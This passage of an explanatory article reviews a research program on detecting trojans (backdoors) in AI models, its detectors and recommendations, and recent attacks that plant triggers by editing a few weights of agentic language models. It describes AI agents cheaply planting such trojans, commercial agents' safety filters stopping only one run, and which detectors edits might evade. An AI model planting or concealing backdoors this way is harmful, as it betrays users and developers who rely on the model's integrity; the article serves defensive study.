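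Overfitting was a constant problem. The testers found that many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of passes through the training data, the accuracy of the models, the type of trigger and the amount of noise. Reese and colleagues conclude that teams had put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. This matters for a customer, who doesn't know what the trigger looks like and may not know how the seller trained the model. Adapting a method to another domain, such as from images to text, also took significant work, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

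Reese and colleagues are more positive about working with few example models, and they report that most performers managed to adapt. One of the most successful methods used distillation to train several "student" models from the suspect one, then compared them with the original using a statistical test on L1 norms (sums of absolute values). If the original contains a trojan, it differs noticeably from its students, presumably because they learn from ordinary inputs and don't pick up behavior that only a trigger would reveal. The method is attractive because the students take the place of a clean reference copy, which TrojAI's customer doesn't have. But Reese and colleagues give no scores for it in their account of the lessons, and training several students for every suspect model would take a lot of computation when the model is large.

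The final report is inconsistent about false alarms. Reese and colleagues write that the program used statistics and patch attacks to overcome the problem of natural trojans. Elsewhere they describe false positives as a persistent challenge and call for new ways to tell natural trojans from planted ones. The second account fits the evidence better. The patch attacks showed, after the fact, how weak the natural triggers were in one set of traffic-sign models, but they did not provide a filter that a customer could apply to any model.

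The threat also changed faster than the tests did. The program began with image classifiers that gave a wrong label when a trigger was present. By its end, the testers were worried about triggers that switch off a chatbot's safety training or make a model write vulnerable code, which they had not originally imagined. They also found it harder to produce enough good test models as the models grew.

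### What the program recommends

Reese and colleagues advise organizations to test AI models before they go into critical systems, either by setting up a dedicated "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or by using a certification body. Reese told SIGNAL Media that he would like to see an equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories, the US company known for testing the safety of electrical goods. Government buyers could then ask for an assessment of a model before acquiring it. For models already in use, he hopes for something like antivirus software.

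Both comparisons have limits. A toaster's faults aren't designed to evade a safety test, whereas an attacker can test a model against any publicly available detector and submit it only once it passes. Antivirus software relies heavily on samples of previously caught malware. The program's trials on public repositories found no coordinated attack, so there is not yet a comparable collection of real trojans, only ones made by researchers.

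Because no single check is enough, Reese and colleagues also recommend several layers of defense:

- choosing training data carefully
- checking a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it
- filtering inputs while the model is in use
- securing the computers that store and run it
- watching continuously for odd behavior

Some of these measures help even when every detector fails. For example, securing the computers makes it harder for an insider to alter a model. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged the training of an AI model. As an example of good practice, they describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models in short-lived environments. Refreshing an environment erases any unauthorized changes made in it. This protects a model while it is running but would not remove a trojan already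 in the original file.

### Trojans planted by editing weights

In November 2026, researchers showed that small, direct edits to a finished model's weights can plant a trojan. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, edited fewer than ten neurons in language models that operate computers as agents. In one model, the trigger produced the attacker's command at least 98.8% of the time. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues at Purdue and Stony Brook (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had AI agents edit models that screen images for harmful content or read text in pictures, for less than $30 per model. The models' accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models can also plant trojans in several other kinds of network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique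 for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its technique.

Weight editing itself is older. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier attack that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents. Such attacks now require less skill, because an attacker can leave most of the work to a commercial AI agent. The commercial agents' safety filters stopped only one of the runs that Dabholkar and colleagues describe.

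The new attacks support IARPA's decision to examine finished models, because the attacker never touches the training data and a search of it would find nothing. But the program's testers planted their trojans mainly by poisoning that data, and many of the detectors were trained to recognize such trojans. The new attacks make large changes to a few weights, whereas fine-tuning on poisoned data changes weights broadly. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues uses only 1,000 selected weights, so it would probably miss edits to others. ICSI's statistics include the most extreme weights in each layer and might therefore reflect an edit, but the classifier that uses them would still need to be trained on examples of edited models.

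BAIT, Purdue's scanner for language models, could miss edited models for a different reason. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the attacker's message without the trigger, and an edited model may not have that tendency. These are inferences from how the detectors work, not test results. Zeng and colleagues caution that a trojan's small effect on ordinary tasks does not prove that it would evade a classifier trained on weights.

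Purpose-built detectors find many of the edits. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build one that works without a clean copy of the model. It caught 91.4% of edited models and flagged 9.7% of unedited ones. If 1 model in 1,000 had been edited, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct. Dabholkar and colleagues asked an AI agent to inspect the weights directly, and it identified every edited model without a false alarm. But they had only seven edited models and did not test an attacker who tries to hide the edits from the agent.

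The attack's low price also helps defenders. At $30 each, a hundred edited models would cost about $3,000, and that many examples would be enough to retrain many of TrojAI's weight analysis detectors. NIST required a retraining mode from round 9 onward for this kind of update.

Microsoft's researchers put more trust in a simpler check, comparing the model with the developer's original. TrojAI's rules had excluded this, but it is often possible when someone has altered a model after its release, because the original is available for download. Users need to know which original to compare, so Zeng and colleagues want model hubs to display each model's provenance before anyone can download it. They also advise users to limit what an agent is allowed to do, so that an undetected trojan can do less damage. The comparison fails if the original already contains the trojan, whether from poisoned data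 or from an insider at the developer. The customer then has only the finished model to examine, as TrojAI assumed.
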